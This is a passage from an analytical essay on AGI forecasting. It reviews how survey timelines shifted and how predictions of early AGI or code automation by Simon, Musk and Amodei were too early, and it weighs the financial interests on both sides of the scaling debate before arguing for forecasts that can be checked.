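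The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061, 45 years away. If that forecast had been about right, the median wait eight years later should have been about 37 years, but it was 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, so it may reflect one large surprise more than a steady bias. The new dates could turn out to be too early.

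### Predictions of early AGI

Forecasts of imminent AGI have a longer record of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within a year or two. Two years later, no company had such a system, and every leading model had just failed ARC Prize's new games.

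Predictions about particular kinds of work have also been too early. *AI Perception vs. Reality* describes how social scientists prepared for self-driving trucks to displace drivers because of forecasts that proved wildly optimistic. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code. He was right about the direction but much too early, even for his own company, which probably adopted AI faster than most.

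Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei's forecast that AGI "could come as early as 2026". This forecast is harder to score because "could" commits him to very little and people disagree about whether Astra counts as AGI.

Sceptics have mostly been too pessimistic about test scores, while enthusiasts have mostly been too optimistic about how soon systems with high scores would produce finished work. These mistakes don't show whether scale plus added methods will produce AGI, but they are a reason to distrust late forecasts that assume some test will stay difficult and early forecasts based only on test scores.

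### Who gains from each view

The laboratories benefit greatly when people believe in scaling. Fortune notes that predictions of early AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that companies make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". But Sarma and colleagues treat the investment as evidence, because the people making it stand to lose money if they are wrong. Although laboratory staff have a stake in the answer, they have also seen models and experiments that outsiders have not, so they are better informed about it.

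Critics of scaling have interests too. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* quotes Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, as doubting that larger models will ever be enough. Rossi works at IBM, which published the article, and the article also promotes an IBM project that combines neural networks with explicit rules. LeCun needs funding for his company, which is developing his alternative to language models. University researchers can't afford to train the largest models, so they would gain if new ideas mattered more than computing power. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on hype, 74% said it was driving the direction of research. They may well be right, but many of them probably compete for funding with the work they think is overhyped.

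None of this makes either side's arguments wrong, and most of these people seem to have believed what they say before they had a financial stake in it. But the financial stakes are a reason to give more weight to forecasts that can be checked. Most respondents to AAAI's questions on hype wanted a public, regularly reviewed collection of predictions about AI. LEAP already does something like this every month, and because it sets its questions in advance, neither side can choose afterwards which predictions to remember.
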